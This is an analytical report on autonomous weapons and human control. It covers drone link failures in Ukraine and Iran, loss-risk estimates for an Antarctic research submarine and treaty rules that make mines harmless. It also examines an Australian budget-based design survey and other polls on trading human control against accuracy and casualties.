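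The participants' later account contradicts this correction, and Euromaidan Press' *UP* (2024) treats that account as confirmation that Musk cut the connection deliberately. But people in a bunker could see only that the connection had stopped, and a boat loses its link just as abruptly when it leaves the coverage area as when somebody switches the coverage off. Ukrainska Pravda's article also gives both versions, later blaming Musk's refusal to enable the service.

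Reuters (2025), citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive. This makes it more plausible that he would intervene in a battle, but the report concerns a separate event and does not establish what happened off Crimea.

Whichever version is right, the operators simultaneously lost the ability to direct the attack and a dependable way to call it off. It is unclear how two boats still returned home.

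Isaacson had written that the drones "washed ashore harmlessly", which understated the risks. On 21 September a crewless boat turned up near the Russian naval base. Militarnyi's *Mysterious surface drone found off the coast of Crimea* (2022) cites an official of the occupation authorities, who said that specialists had examined part of the boat and then blown it up at sea, and that many people heard the explosion. If the boat came from the failed attack, as seems likely, Russia had a chance to study the design, and the people who found it may have been close to live explosives.

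The makers learned a lot about communications and navigation from the two boats that returned. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol again at the end of October. Its newer boats have three interconnected communication systems, so losing one does not necessarily end the attack or the chance of recalling the boat. Ukrainska Pravda reports that such communication equipment costs more than $300,000, while Reuters put the cost of an entire Ukrainian boat at roughly $250,000. The figures probably describe different models, but either way communications take a large part of the design budget.

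Most Ukrainian sea drones now return from successful missions, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Better communication links may have helped, but some drones also now fire weapons instead of ramming their targets, so they can return afterwards.

### The American drone in Iran in 2011

In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American reconnaissance drone that had come down on its territory almost intact. The drone was designed to fly back to base if it lost its data link, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. Because it did not return, Loren Thompson, a defence analyst quoted by the newspaper, thought a software or mechanical failure was likely.

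John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research institute, similarly reasoned in the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* that somebody could have jammed the link, but that the drone should then have retraced its route. NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* gives both the American explanation and Iran's, which is that an electronic warfare system interfered with the navigation signals.

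Either explanation shows a limit of automatic return, which can work without the link but still needs a working computer and a correct position. A fault in the drone's computer could have both cut the link and disabled the return function. If Iran had misled the navigation system, the drone could have tried to return home and flown to the wrong place.

Once the drone was on the ground, the United States had only poor options. American officials considered missions to destroy it. President Obama said the United States had asked for it back, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Return to Sender* reports that Iranian officials refused. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said it was difficult to know how much Iran would learn from the parts. Thompson pointed out that the drone's software was highly encrypted. Encryption can partly replace retrieval because it protects data even after an enemy captures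 the drone, but it cannot hide a wing's shape or materials.

### Research submarines under the ice

These two cases do not give a rate of loss, because uneventful returns seldom make the news. Engineers at Britain's National Oceanography Centre have published loss estimates for Autosub3, an uncrewed research submarine 6.7 metres long that travels under Antarctic ice. A ship can recover it if it breaks down in open water, but probably not if it breaks down under an ice shelf, which is how the centre lost its predecessor, Autosub2, in 2005.

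*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) assesses the risk of losing the submarine on an expedition to Pine Island Glacier. Autosub3 had never been lost, so there was no record of losses from which to calculate a rate. Instead, eight outside experts judged how likely each of 63 faults from earlier missions would be to cause a loss in different waters. For the same faults, they put the average chance of loss at about 2% in open water and about 26% under an ice shelf.

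The experts disagreed widely, with individual averages for the ice shelf ranging from 7% to 39%, so Brito and Griffiths built an optimistic and a pessimistic model. Both models gave a risk far above what the centre's director was willing to accept.

| Planned missions | Acceptable chance of loss | Estimated chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% |
| Minimum set, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% |
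| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% |
| Full set, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% |

Engineers redesigned a part that had failed and decided to monitor the submarine over a first stretch before they sent it under the ice. Monitoring reduces the risk because many faults appear early. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres, but by only 2 more over the next 70. A submarine that had survived the first 30 kilometres therefore had about a 98% chance (0.88 ÷ 0.90) of surviving the next 70. With the redesigned part, monitored stretches of 28 to 48 kilometres brought the estimated risk of every plan within the director's limit.

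The submarine Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the ice shelf and returned from all its missions. On one of them, it hit the ice 55 kilometres in. Experts judged that this fault had a 58% chance of causing a loss, but the damaged submarine made it out. The engineers put the risk of two further missions at about 9%, the director authorised them, and both succeeded.

One successful expedition cannot confirm the estimates. Even if the true risk of loss had been 53%, the submarine would have returned almost half the time. Weapons also face dangers that Autosub3 did not. A crew that watched an armed drone over friendly ground before sending it on would find a bad motor or a loose cable, but would learn little about jamming or enemy fire, which are likely to be worst near the target.

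### Mines and submunitions that must become harmless

Governments accepted unattended weapons long before the current UN talks on autonomous ones, on condition that the weapons become harmless. A naval contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and nobody decides whether to attack that ship. The governments that signed the 1907 Hague Convention on such mines acknowledged in its opening that it was impossible to forbid them at the time. The convention (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian) bans unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the people laying them lose control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they have missed.

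The one-hour limit starts when human control is lost. It does not apply to explosive boats, but Ukraine's boats were 60 to 90 minutes from their target when the link failed. A similar rule would have required them to disarm themselves before or just as they arrived.

The convention also requires states to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and to remove their own mines after a war. Once nobody is watching the mines, states must warn shipping of the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs permit. States that did not yet have suitable mines only had to convert their stock as soon as possible.

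The rules apply only if every state fighting in a war has joined the convention. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have therefore never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although they have influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. So the convention is better evidence of what governments thought reasonable than of what their navies did.

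The rules on landmines are more exact. *Amended Protocol II*, agreed in 1996, belongs to the UN convention under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. It defines remotely delivered mines as those dropped from aircraft or delivered by artillery, missiles or similar means. Its technical annex covers self-destruction and self-deactivation, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *CCW Amended Protocol II* notes. Makers must design remotely delivered anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

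If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, but no more than ten could still work after 120 days. If the self-destruct device left all 1,000, the back-up would have to disable 990 of them. Those 990 would still contain explosive, and a farmer could not tell them from the ten live ones.

These are design limits, and the failure rate in use may be higher. Testers would again need 2,995 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. Mines that land in mud, snow or trees may also behave differently from mines on a test range. If 5% of the 10,000 mines stayed live, people would return to 500 live mines instead of ten.

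The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but Article 2 exempts those whose features avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and must have both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

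An exempt submunition is close to an autonomous weapon, because it detects its own target after release. The negotiators did not require a data link, approval of each strike or a veto, and they set no maximum failure rate. Inspectors can check for the two electronic devices by taking apart a few samples, which is far easier than running thousands of trials to measure a failure rate. But a state could meet every condition in Article 2 and still leave live submunitions behind.

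## The Australian study in which citizens designed two systems within a budget

Between 13 March and 22 May 2023, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 1,980 Australians to design an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs, both within a limited budget. The public seldom has a say in the design of weapons, although it pays for them and supplies the soldiers who use them. The study is the source of the claim that focusing on human control might overlook reliability, verifiability and retrievability.

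### Choosing within a budget

Most earlier surveys asked people whether they supported autonomous weapons, or how strongly they agreed with a statement about them. A respondent to such a survey can call human control, accuracy and accountability all very important, because she does not have to give up one to get another. Researchers call the resulting exaggeration hypothetical bias.

Participatory value evaluation is a survey method meant to reduce this bias. Respondents see the options open to a decision-maker, with the cost and likely consequences of each. They then choose a combination that fits within a fixed budget and write down their reasons. Niek Mouter and other Dutch researchers developed the method to measure what government policies are worth to citizens, and the Dutch government has used it to consult people on COVID-19, transport and flood protection. According to Boshuijzen-van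 Burken and colleagues, nobody had used the method in Australia before, or for military technology anywhere.

In the Australian survey, an on-screen meter showed what each design cost. Lead researcher Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken told the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2023) that participants whose meter was in the red had to give something up. Nobody could submit a design that went over budget, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the available options. Experts helped set the prices so that the choices would be realistic.

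The participants came from an online panel run by Dynata. The researchers wanted them to resemble the Australian population in age, gender and education, and corrected the remaining differences by weighting. They divided the sample into 42 groups, such as women in their thirties with a university degree. If a group made up 3% of the population but only 2% of the sample, each of its members counted one and a half times. Weighting cannot correct for other differences, so if people who join online panels trust technology more than others of the same age, gender and education, the results will lean towards trust.

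### The workshop behind the options

Citizens could choose only from the options that the researchers gave them. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe how they developed these options in *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*. They interviewed seven of the 18 people they invited, then held an online workshop with 17 of the 46 people they invited. The workshop participants were five engineers, four lawyers, three ethicists and five people from other backgrounds.

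In a two-hour workshop held by video call, participants typed their ideas on a shared virtual whiteboard under fruit and animal nicknames, so that rank and confidence would have less influence. They listed threats to Australia, proposed autonomous systems to counter them, and named 51 values the systems should respect. They then matched values to three example systems: a tree-planting drone, a mine-clearing vessel and a bomber drone. The researchers kept the two military systems because one is defensive and the other offensive, and because the workshop had produced enough material on both. In the survey, citizens could add a seed-spreading clasp to the bomber, apparently a remnant of the tree-planting drone.

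The workshop participants saw a clear conflict between keeping a person in the loop and responding quickly. They concluded that the conflict came mainly from distrust of autonomous systems, not technical limits. That explanation is only partly convincing. Distrust may explain why people want an operator to approve strikes, but the operator would need time to decide even if people trusted the machine.

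Several of the workshop's suggestions that bear directly on verifiability and retrievability did not become options in the survey. For the mine-clearing vessel, participants had proposed thorough testing and the automatic destruction of valuable data if the vessel got lost. For the bombing drone, they had proposed a log of its decisions and a demonstration that it could hit intended targets and spare others. The researchers had to leave out a great deal, since few people would finish a survey about 51 values, but their choices affected which values could turn out to be popular.

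The interviews and the workshop did not include serving members of the Australian Defence Force or people outside Australia, because including them would have complicated ethics approval and delayed the project beyond its funding. The options were therefore developed without the people who would operate the weapons or those most likely to live near their targets. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend including both groups in future research.

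### Results for the minesweeping submarine

Participants started with a submarine that detonates a mine by itself if it identifies one with 99% certainty. They could improve it with four sliders, each with four positions. One slider added human control, and another added batteries, which the researchers linked to reliability. The third added sonar sensors, and the fourth increased the share of components from Australia and its allies.

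| Human control over the submarine | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No added control | 31% |
| The submarine needs permission when it is less than 99% certain | 61% |
| It always needs permission | 6% |
| It always needs permission, and a person monitors it every hour | 1% |

Human control over the submarine was the feature that participants increased least often, but the difference was small. About 68% added some control, while 76% increased the share of local components and 78% added sensors. The difference was much greater at the high end of the sliders, where only 7% chose one of the two strictest control settings, while 25% chose one of the two highest settings for local components and 22% did so for sensors.

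The setting that 61% chose is a mild form of human control. The standard submarine already acts alone only when it is at least 99% sure. If it would otherwise leave doubtful objects where they are, asking a person about them takes no decision away from the machine and may clear more mines, in which case human control would make the submarine more reliable. In the survey, asking a person cost only money, but radio barely works under water, so a real submarine might have to wait a long time for an answer or surface to get one.

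### How the cluster analysis works

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used latent class cluster analysis to find which features people commonly combined, because averages do not show this. The method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of making each choice. Software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that make the participants' choices most likely, so the researchers do not have to define the groups in advance.

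For example, members of one group of drone designers had a 45% chance of choosing extra batteries and a 42% chance of choosing video. A standard model of this kind treats choices within a group as independent, so it predicts that 0.45 × 0.42, or about 19%, of the group chose both.

A model with more groups fits the data better even if the extra groups only describe chance patterns. The researchers therefore used the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises complexity:

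BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

L is the likelihood of the observed choices under the model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of participants. A lower score is better. For the submarine, the score was 15,017 with three groups, 14,833 with four and 14,899 with five, so the researchers chose four. For the drone, the score was lowest with three groups. The models' estimated misclassification rate was about 1% of participants for the submarine and 6% for the drone.

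### Four groups of submarine designers

The study numbers its groups, but this section names them by what their members chose, which is easier to follow. Scores range from 0, if everyone in the group left the slider at its starting position, to 100, if everyone moved it all the way. Each step is worth about 33 points.

| Group | Share of participants | Human control | Batteries | Sensors | Local components |
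|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of everything | 69% | 27 | 30 | 40 | 43 |
| Mostly batteries | 15% | 8 | 69 | 38 | 28 |
| Mostly human control | 8% | 71 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Almost no changes | 9% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

These figures come from the study's tables. The study's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 68 instead of 71 for human control in the third row, but the pattern is the same.

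Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the participants who changed almost nothing may have had trouble moving the sliders, wanted none of the improvements, or failed to take the survey seriously. Nearly all of them are among the 31% of participants who added no human control. Without them, that share falls to about a quarter.

Compared with the group that bought some of everything, the group that favoured human control scored 14 points lower on batteries, 23 points lower on sensors and 25 points lower on local components. The group that favoured batteries scored 19 points lower on human control and 15 points lower on local components.

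People's general opinions fitted their designs fairly well. In the group that favoured batteries, 65% supported developing autonomous systems that can detect and strike targets, compared with 33% in the group that favoured human control. Age, gender, education and region did not significantly predict which group someone belonged to.

### Results for the bombing drone

For the second task, the researchers told participants that a drone could detect and strike targets by itself and had hit the intended target in 98% of cases. Participants could spend their budget on any of seven features. This time there were no sliders, so they either bought a feature or did without it.

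| Feature | All participants | Group without human assistance (58%) | Group with emergency communication (23%) | Group with human assistance (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Extra batteries | 32% | 45% | 0% | 29% |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28% | 0% | 42% | 99% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% | 30% | 16% | 23% |
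| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

Only 28% of participants bought human-assisted decision making, but others bought a geographical restriction, which is also a form of human control over the drone because people set the limit in advance. The group percentages imply that between about 46% and 50% of participants bought at least one of these two features, and many of them chose the restriction instead of an operator.

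It is also unclear why emergency communication was popular. Some participants seem to have wanted it for reaching the drone or friendly troops if an enemy attacked the usual channels. Others wrote about living in remote areas or losing their phone and internet connections during bushfires. This second group may have wanted better communication for people on the ground, in which case their choice is little evidence of how they wanted to control a weapon.

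Participants added human control to the submarine more than twice as often as they added human assistance to the drone, but their written comments suggested the opposite preference. Many wrote that people should be involved when lives are at stake, and that a submarine deep under water could manage with less supervision. This mismatch may be due to how the options were presented. The submarine had a slider with a mild first step, whereas the drone had only one form of human assistance, which participants had to add in full or not at all.

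Among participants who had added no human control to the submarine, 23% bought human assistance for the drone. Overall, 28% bought it, so the share among the other participants was about 30%. If the survey had mainly measured a settled attitude to human control, the gap between 23% and 30% should have been much larger. Some people who behaved differently in the two tasks may have been responding sensibly to different risks, and others to the prices or the format.

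### Whether human control crowded out batteries

In the drone group where nearly everyone bought human assistance, 29% bought extra batteries, compared with 45% in the group where nobody bought human assistance. The groups contain roughly 375 and 1,150 people, so the gap of 16 percentage points is unlikely to be due to sampling error. It is the study's most direct numerical evidence that paying for human control displaced other purchases.

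The percentages imply that people in the group with human assistance bought an average of 2.1 features, of which 1.1 were features other than human assistance. People in the group without it bought an average of 1.9, so human assistance replaced about 0.8 of another feature per person.

Emergency communication fell the most, from 28% to zero. Batteries and swarm mode each fell by 16 percentage points, and the geographical restriction and the seed clasp each fell by 7. Video fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. In this survey, people who paid for human assistance gave up some reliability, as far as batteries are a measure of it, but hardly any ability to check what the drone had done.

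It is much less clear that human control was the reason. Under a tight budget, spending more on one feature means spending less on others, whatever the designer thinks of them. The group that always bought emergency communication bought no extra batteries, so by the same reasoning, emergency communication displaced batteries more completely than human assistance did. Displacement also happened in reverse, as the submarine designers who favoured batteries gave up human control.

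The comparison is partly circular as well. The software formed the groups from people's choices, and the groups differ partly in whether people bought human assistance. Those who bought it had less money left for batteries. The analysis also fits the data imperfectly, because a budget makes choices depend on each other. Someone who has bought two expensive features cannot buy a third, even if she belongs to a group that likes it.

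The result is also hard to interpret because the results tables give each feature's popularity but not its price, and prices seem to have differed considerably. People in the group with human assistance bought slightly more than two features on average, so some must have bought at least three. If all seven features had been priced equally, three would have cost 43% of the total, but the budget covered only about a quarter. A feature could therefore be popular because it was cheap, so 28% understates how much people wanted human assistance if it was one of the expensive features and overstates it if it was one of the cheap ones.

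Researchers could distinguish the effects of preference and price by giving different participants different prices and budgets. If people who bought human control still didn't buy batteries when they could easily afford both, the budget would not explain their choice. The published analysis does not include this comparison.

The survey also left out the trade-off that matters most under heavy jamming, between having a human approve each strike and being able to complete it. Participants could click on a symbol to read about a feature's advantages and disadvantages, but the meter counted only money. Nobody asked them whether they would give up 189 correct strikes to prevent 13 wrong ones, as in the hypothetical example of 1,000 strikes.

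### Batteries, video and written comments as measures of value

The survey measured reliability mainly through batteries. A spare battery makes a drone more likely to finish its mission but does not help it tell a bus from a missile launcher. Participants who thought 98% accuracy was too low could not buy higher accuracy. The submarine task was somewhat broader because more sensors might help the submarine find mines, although the researchers classed this as sensitivity. The share of participants who bought extra batteries for the drone, 32%, is therefore a poor estimate of how many people care about reliability.

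Participants also bought the same feature for different reasons. Some wanted more batteries so that the submarine could work for longer, while one wanted them "to ensure the submarine can get home", which concerns retrievability. Neither task had a separate option for recovering a system or making it harmless, so the survey didn't measure how many people would have paid for one. The evidence on retrievability comes from written comments, especially by people who bought batteries, swarm mode or emergency communication.

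Two researchers separately sorted the explanations of the first 300 participants into categories. They then agreed on a common list and applied it to the explanations of 700 participants, about a third of the sample. This is a reasonable way to find out what concerns people have, but the paper describes themes as frequent or rare without giving counts, so readers cannot tell whether retrieval mattered to 5% of participants or to 40%.

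The researchers included video mainly to represent accountability and accuracy, but many participants who chose it wrote about confirming that the drone had hit the right target, settling disputes or improving later versions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues concluded that people valued video more for verifiability than for accountability. The two overlap, because a recording that shows who was bombed can serve both purposes, and some of the quoted comments explicitly mention accountability. Video also helps only after a strike. The study did not offer testing before use, so the results don't show whether the 40% who bought video cared about such testing.

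In their comments, participants mostly explained human control as a way to prevent mistakes or to make sure that someone was accountable, whereas the researchers had treated it as valuable in itself. One participant wrote of the submarine, "As long as the device is reliable and sensitive then autonomous functionality is fine". For this person, a reliable machine reduces the need for an operator, so it makes sense to buy sensors instead of control to reach the same goal. Others rejected full automation however well it worked, and some feared that machines would take over. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe people with such strong views as a very small group.

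They also argue that people who chose human assistance for the drone prefer solutions that involve people over purely technical ones, because video was their next most popular choice. The figures do not support this well. Video was the most popular feature overall, and the group that bought no human assistance chose it slightly more often (42%) than the group that did (38%).

### The third who opposed autonomous weapons

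Before the design tasks, the researchers asked participants what they thought of autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. They reported that 33% were opposed, a figure that combines two different answers. The researchers found it notable that these participants then designed systems with widely varying degrees of human control.

| Opinion on developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target | Share |
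|---|---|
| Support | 54% |
| Do not support, unless they do it better than humans | 25% |
| Do not support, even if they do it better than humans | 8% |
| Don't know | 13% |

Only 8% rejected the technology regardless of how well it performed. Another 25% said their support depended on performance, so up to 79% might accept a weapon that detected and struck targets better than people do. People in this second group are being consistent if they spend their budget on better sensors instead of human control.

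The design tasks also gave firm opponents no way to refuse to build the systems. Opponents could only improve the designs or leave them as they were, and one who bought nothing would have ended up with a drone that bombed people without human approval. Her purchases show which version she disliked least, but she may still have opposed the whole idea.

Participants who supported autonomous weapons often wanted human control too. Even in the drone group where nearly everyone bought human assistance, 46% supported the technology and 42% did not. Many supporters evidently wanted a weapon that could act alone but that people would still help direct.

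The study supports its summary's cautious claim about overlooked values, since participants paid for video and batteries and many wrote about getting the systems back. Its introduction makes the stronger claim that other values are "equally or more important" to the public. That ranking depends on the prices, the list of options and whether participants bought control on a slider or as a single purchase. A survey with a cheap veto and an expensive battery might have produced a different order.

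### Limits and funding

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the numerical differences between the two tasks, because the systems, the values and the format all changed. They suggest testing different systems with the same format, or the same system with different formats. They also note that the survey may not have suited blind people, and that they tried unsuccessfully to discuss its design with neurodiverse and Indigenous people.

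The time and place probably affected the answers too. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was a year old, and videos of drone attacks were easy to find. Many participants mentioned Australia's distance from its allies, its long supply lines, and its floods and fires. These worries help explain the demand for local components and emergency communication, which might be less popular in a country closer to its allies, such as Belgium. The researchers recommend repeating the survey in countries that have military partnerships with Australia.

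The Australian government paid for the study through Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre. According to Defence Connect, the centre dates from 2018 and focuses on industry-led collaborations. UNSW lists the centre as a partner in its work on value-sensitive design, along with the Australian and US defence departments. Boshuijzen-van Burken has served as a reservist in the Dutch army since 2000. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that aligning weapons with people's values would make the weapons more ethical, help the armed forces to adopt them and increase public support.

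A defence funder could welcome evidence that the public does not insist on an operator. The researchers also had an interest in the method because Mouter had helped to develop it. They judged its first use in Australia to be quite successful. These interests do not show that anyone distorted the results, and the paper includes many comments from people who distrust autonomous weapons. But they are a good reason for a team without these connections to repeat the study.

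An outside team could begin with the existing data, which are not public but can be viewed on reasonable request to the researchers. It could calculate how much money each participant had left. If many of those who bought human assistance for the drone but not extra batteries could have afforded both, the budget did not force them to go without the batteries.

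## What other surveys and expert panels found about trading control for performance

The Australian participants traded some features for others, but nobody asked them how many lives human control was worth. Other researchers have come closer to that question. Some kept the outcome of an attack the same and changed only who chose the target. Others described a machine that was more accurate than a person, or one that saved soldiers' lives. Most people preferred human control when it didn't make the outcome worse, but many gave it up when told it would mean more mistakes or casualties.

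### Polls that attach no cost to human control

The polls that campaigners cite most often don't mention a trade-off between control and performance. In 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". In *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...*, Ipsos reported that 61% were against using them in war and 22% supported it. India was an exception, with 50% in support and 37% opposed. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition to killer robots* (2019) used the result to call for a ban that would keep the use of force under human control.

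The survey question did not specify what an army would use instead, or whether the weapon made more mistakes than a soldier. Someone could therefore oppose the weapon because they expected it to kill the wrong people, thought it wrong in principle, or opposed war altogether. When Ipsos asked opponents for their reasons in 2020, about 66% said such weapons would cross a moral line and 53% said they would be unaccountable.

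A more recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), also leaves out accuracy. It covered 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and in each set the AI's role ranged from giving advice to acting alone.

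A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The midpoint is 4, though Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place.) People in China and Taiwan were more supportive overall than Europeans and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses.

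It is hard to tell how much of the low rating is due to the missing operator, because the tasks also differed. Other lethal uses included identifying targets for future air strikes and suggesting ways to attack during a battle. Only the autonomous system destroyed anything. A clearer test would describe the same attack with and without a person's approval.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make decisions about life and death without human control. People who objected on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but the ratings were about four times as strongly associated with people's general views of AI's benefits to society. Perhaps people who think AI works well in civilian life expect it to work well in war, though the researchers did not ask how accurate respondents thought the weapon would be.

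Opinion also depends on what rivals are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Views changed if another country was believed to be working on them. People who change their minds for this reason may still think the weapons are dangerous and worse than human soldiers.

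The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. Horowitz built on her survey in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) by varying the military situation. Opposition weakened substantially when the autonomous weapon was more useful than the alternatives.

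In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to the conclusion that the public was less hostile to autonomous weapons than her survey had suggested. The two surveys partly measured different things. Her question better measures people's first reaction, while the other survey's question tests whether that reaction holds when there is a military reason to use the weapon. Neither can show what people would think after seeing such a weapon used in a real war.

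### Drones that misidentify fewer civilians

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues based mainly in Prague, reports the most direct test of the trade-off, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. The type of enemy had no significant effect, and support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

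An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers shows that the response to risk can be large. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 US adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and had to choose between two drones. A pilot chose the target for one, and a computer program for the other.

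The control group read nothing about how often either drone mistook civilians for insurgents, and only 7% of its members preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups read that data from previous operations showed either an equal risk of this mistake or a higher risk for the human-piloted drone.

The researchers compared the groups by odds, which are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not. The odds were 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075, in the control group and about twice as high among people who read that the risks were equal. Among those who read that the piloted drone carried a modestly higher risk, the odds were 10.24 times those in the equal-risk group. Among those who read that it carried a much higher risk, the odds were only 1.24 times those in the modestly-higher-risk group, a difference that could be due to chance. If the ratios are not adjusted for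 differences between the groups, the odds can be converted back into approximate percentages.

| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the relative risk | 7% |
| The same for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with the human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | about 66% |

Of the Americans surveyed, about 87% chose the human pilot when the risks were equal, but only about 39% did when the pilot was modestly more likely to misidentify civilians. Many evidently valued human control, but not enough to accept more mistakes. About a third still chose the pilot when the difference in risk was large. Some of them probably rejected machine killing on principle, and others may have missed or disbelieved the risk figures.

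Part of the initial preference for a pilot came from beliefs about accuracy. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the risk of misidentification was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who guessed that the risks were about equal still tended to choose the pilot.

Accountability made less difference than critics of autonomous weapons might expect. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. People in these surveys may still care about accountability but doubt that officers would really be punished, or give more weight to preventing deaths than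 to assigning blame afterwards.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if the weapons prove better at telling targets from civilians. That is too confident, because their respondents chose between two hypothetical drones and people tend to forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. One widely shared video of a drone hitting a school might undo the effect of a low error rate on public support.

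The experiment also covers only one side of reliability, avoiding wrong strikes. Participants never had to choose between a piloted drone that often loses its data link and an autonomous one that completes its mission but sometimes hits the wrong target. They also couldn't choose a drone that finds targets by itself but needs a person to approve each strike, which many might have preferred to either option.

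### Japanese civilians and Dutch defence staff

A Japanese survey found more people willing to use an autonomous weapon than unwilling. Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, collected 1,200 online responses in 2022 and kept 445 after quality checks. Respondents imagined leading Country A in a war and having to decide whether to send soldiers into a city in Country B.

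In one survey scenario, sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties among the respondents' own troops, 100 among enemy fighters and 100 among enemy civilians. Sending autonomous weapons would cause no casualties on their own side and 100 in total on the enemy side, Country B. Of the respondents, 48.8% said they would use the weapons, 24.0% said they would not and 27.2% found it hard to decide.

Arai and Matsumoto contrast this with a 2019 article by Verdiesen and colleagues, in which Dutch respondents were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones. Verdiesen's *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2017) describes a similar experiment with 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. Each read about an attack by either a human-operated drone or one of two versions of an autonomous weapon. Although the actions and outcome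 were the same in every scenario, staff had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone and supported its actions more. They also thought it showed more respect for human dignity, but they judged the attacks equally fair.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Dutch staff had nothing to gain from giving up human control, because the outcome was the same either way. In the Japanese scenario, the autonomous weapon reduced casualties from 210 to 100 and kept Country A's soldiers out of danger. The alternative to the autonomous weapon was also different, a remotely operated drone in the Dutch study and soldiers in the Japanese one. A Dutch officer given the same casualty figures might make the same choice as most of the Japanese respondents.

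Arai and Matsumoto suggest that public opinion of autonomous weapons was once negative and has become more positive, partly because of technological progress. Their survey cannot show this, because it differs from the Dutch one in country, respondents and question as well as date.

Their own data include a better comparison. When they replaced the autonomous weapon with a remotely controlled one, the share willing to use the weapon rose from 48.8% to 57.1%. They call this difference insignificant. But an eight-point gap among 445 people would be significant by a standard test if the undecided are counted as not choosing the weapon. The evidence is weaker if the undecided are left out. The result is at least consistent with the American and Dutch preference for a human operator when the outcome is the same.

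Many respondents also seem not to have accepted the scenario's numbers. About 37% said that using autonomous weapons would increase civilian casualties in Country B. This was impossible under the scenario, because sending soldiers would cause 100 civilian casualties there, while using the weapons would cause 100 casualties in total. Of those who expected an increase, 41% would still use the weapons, compared with 78% of those who expected fewer civilian casualties.

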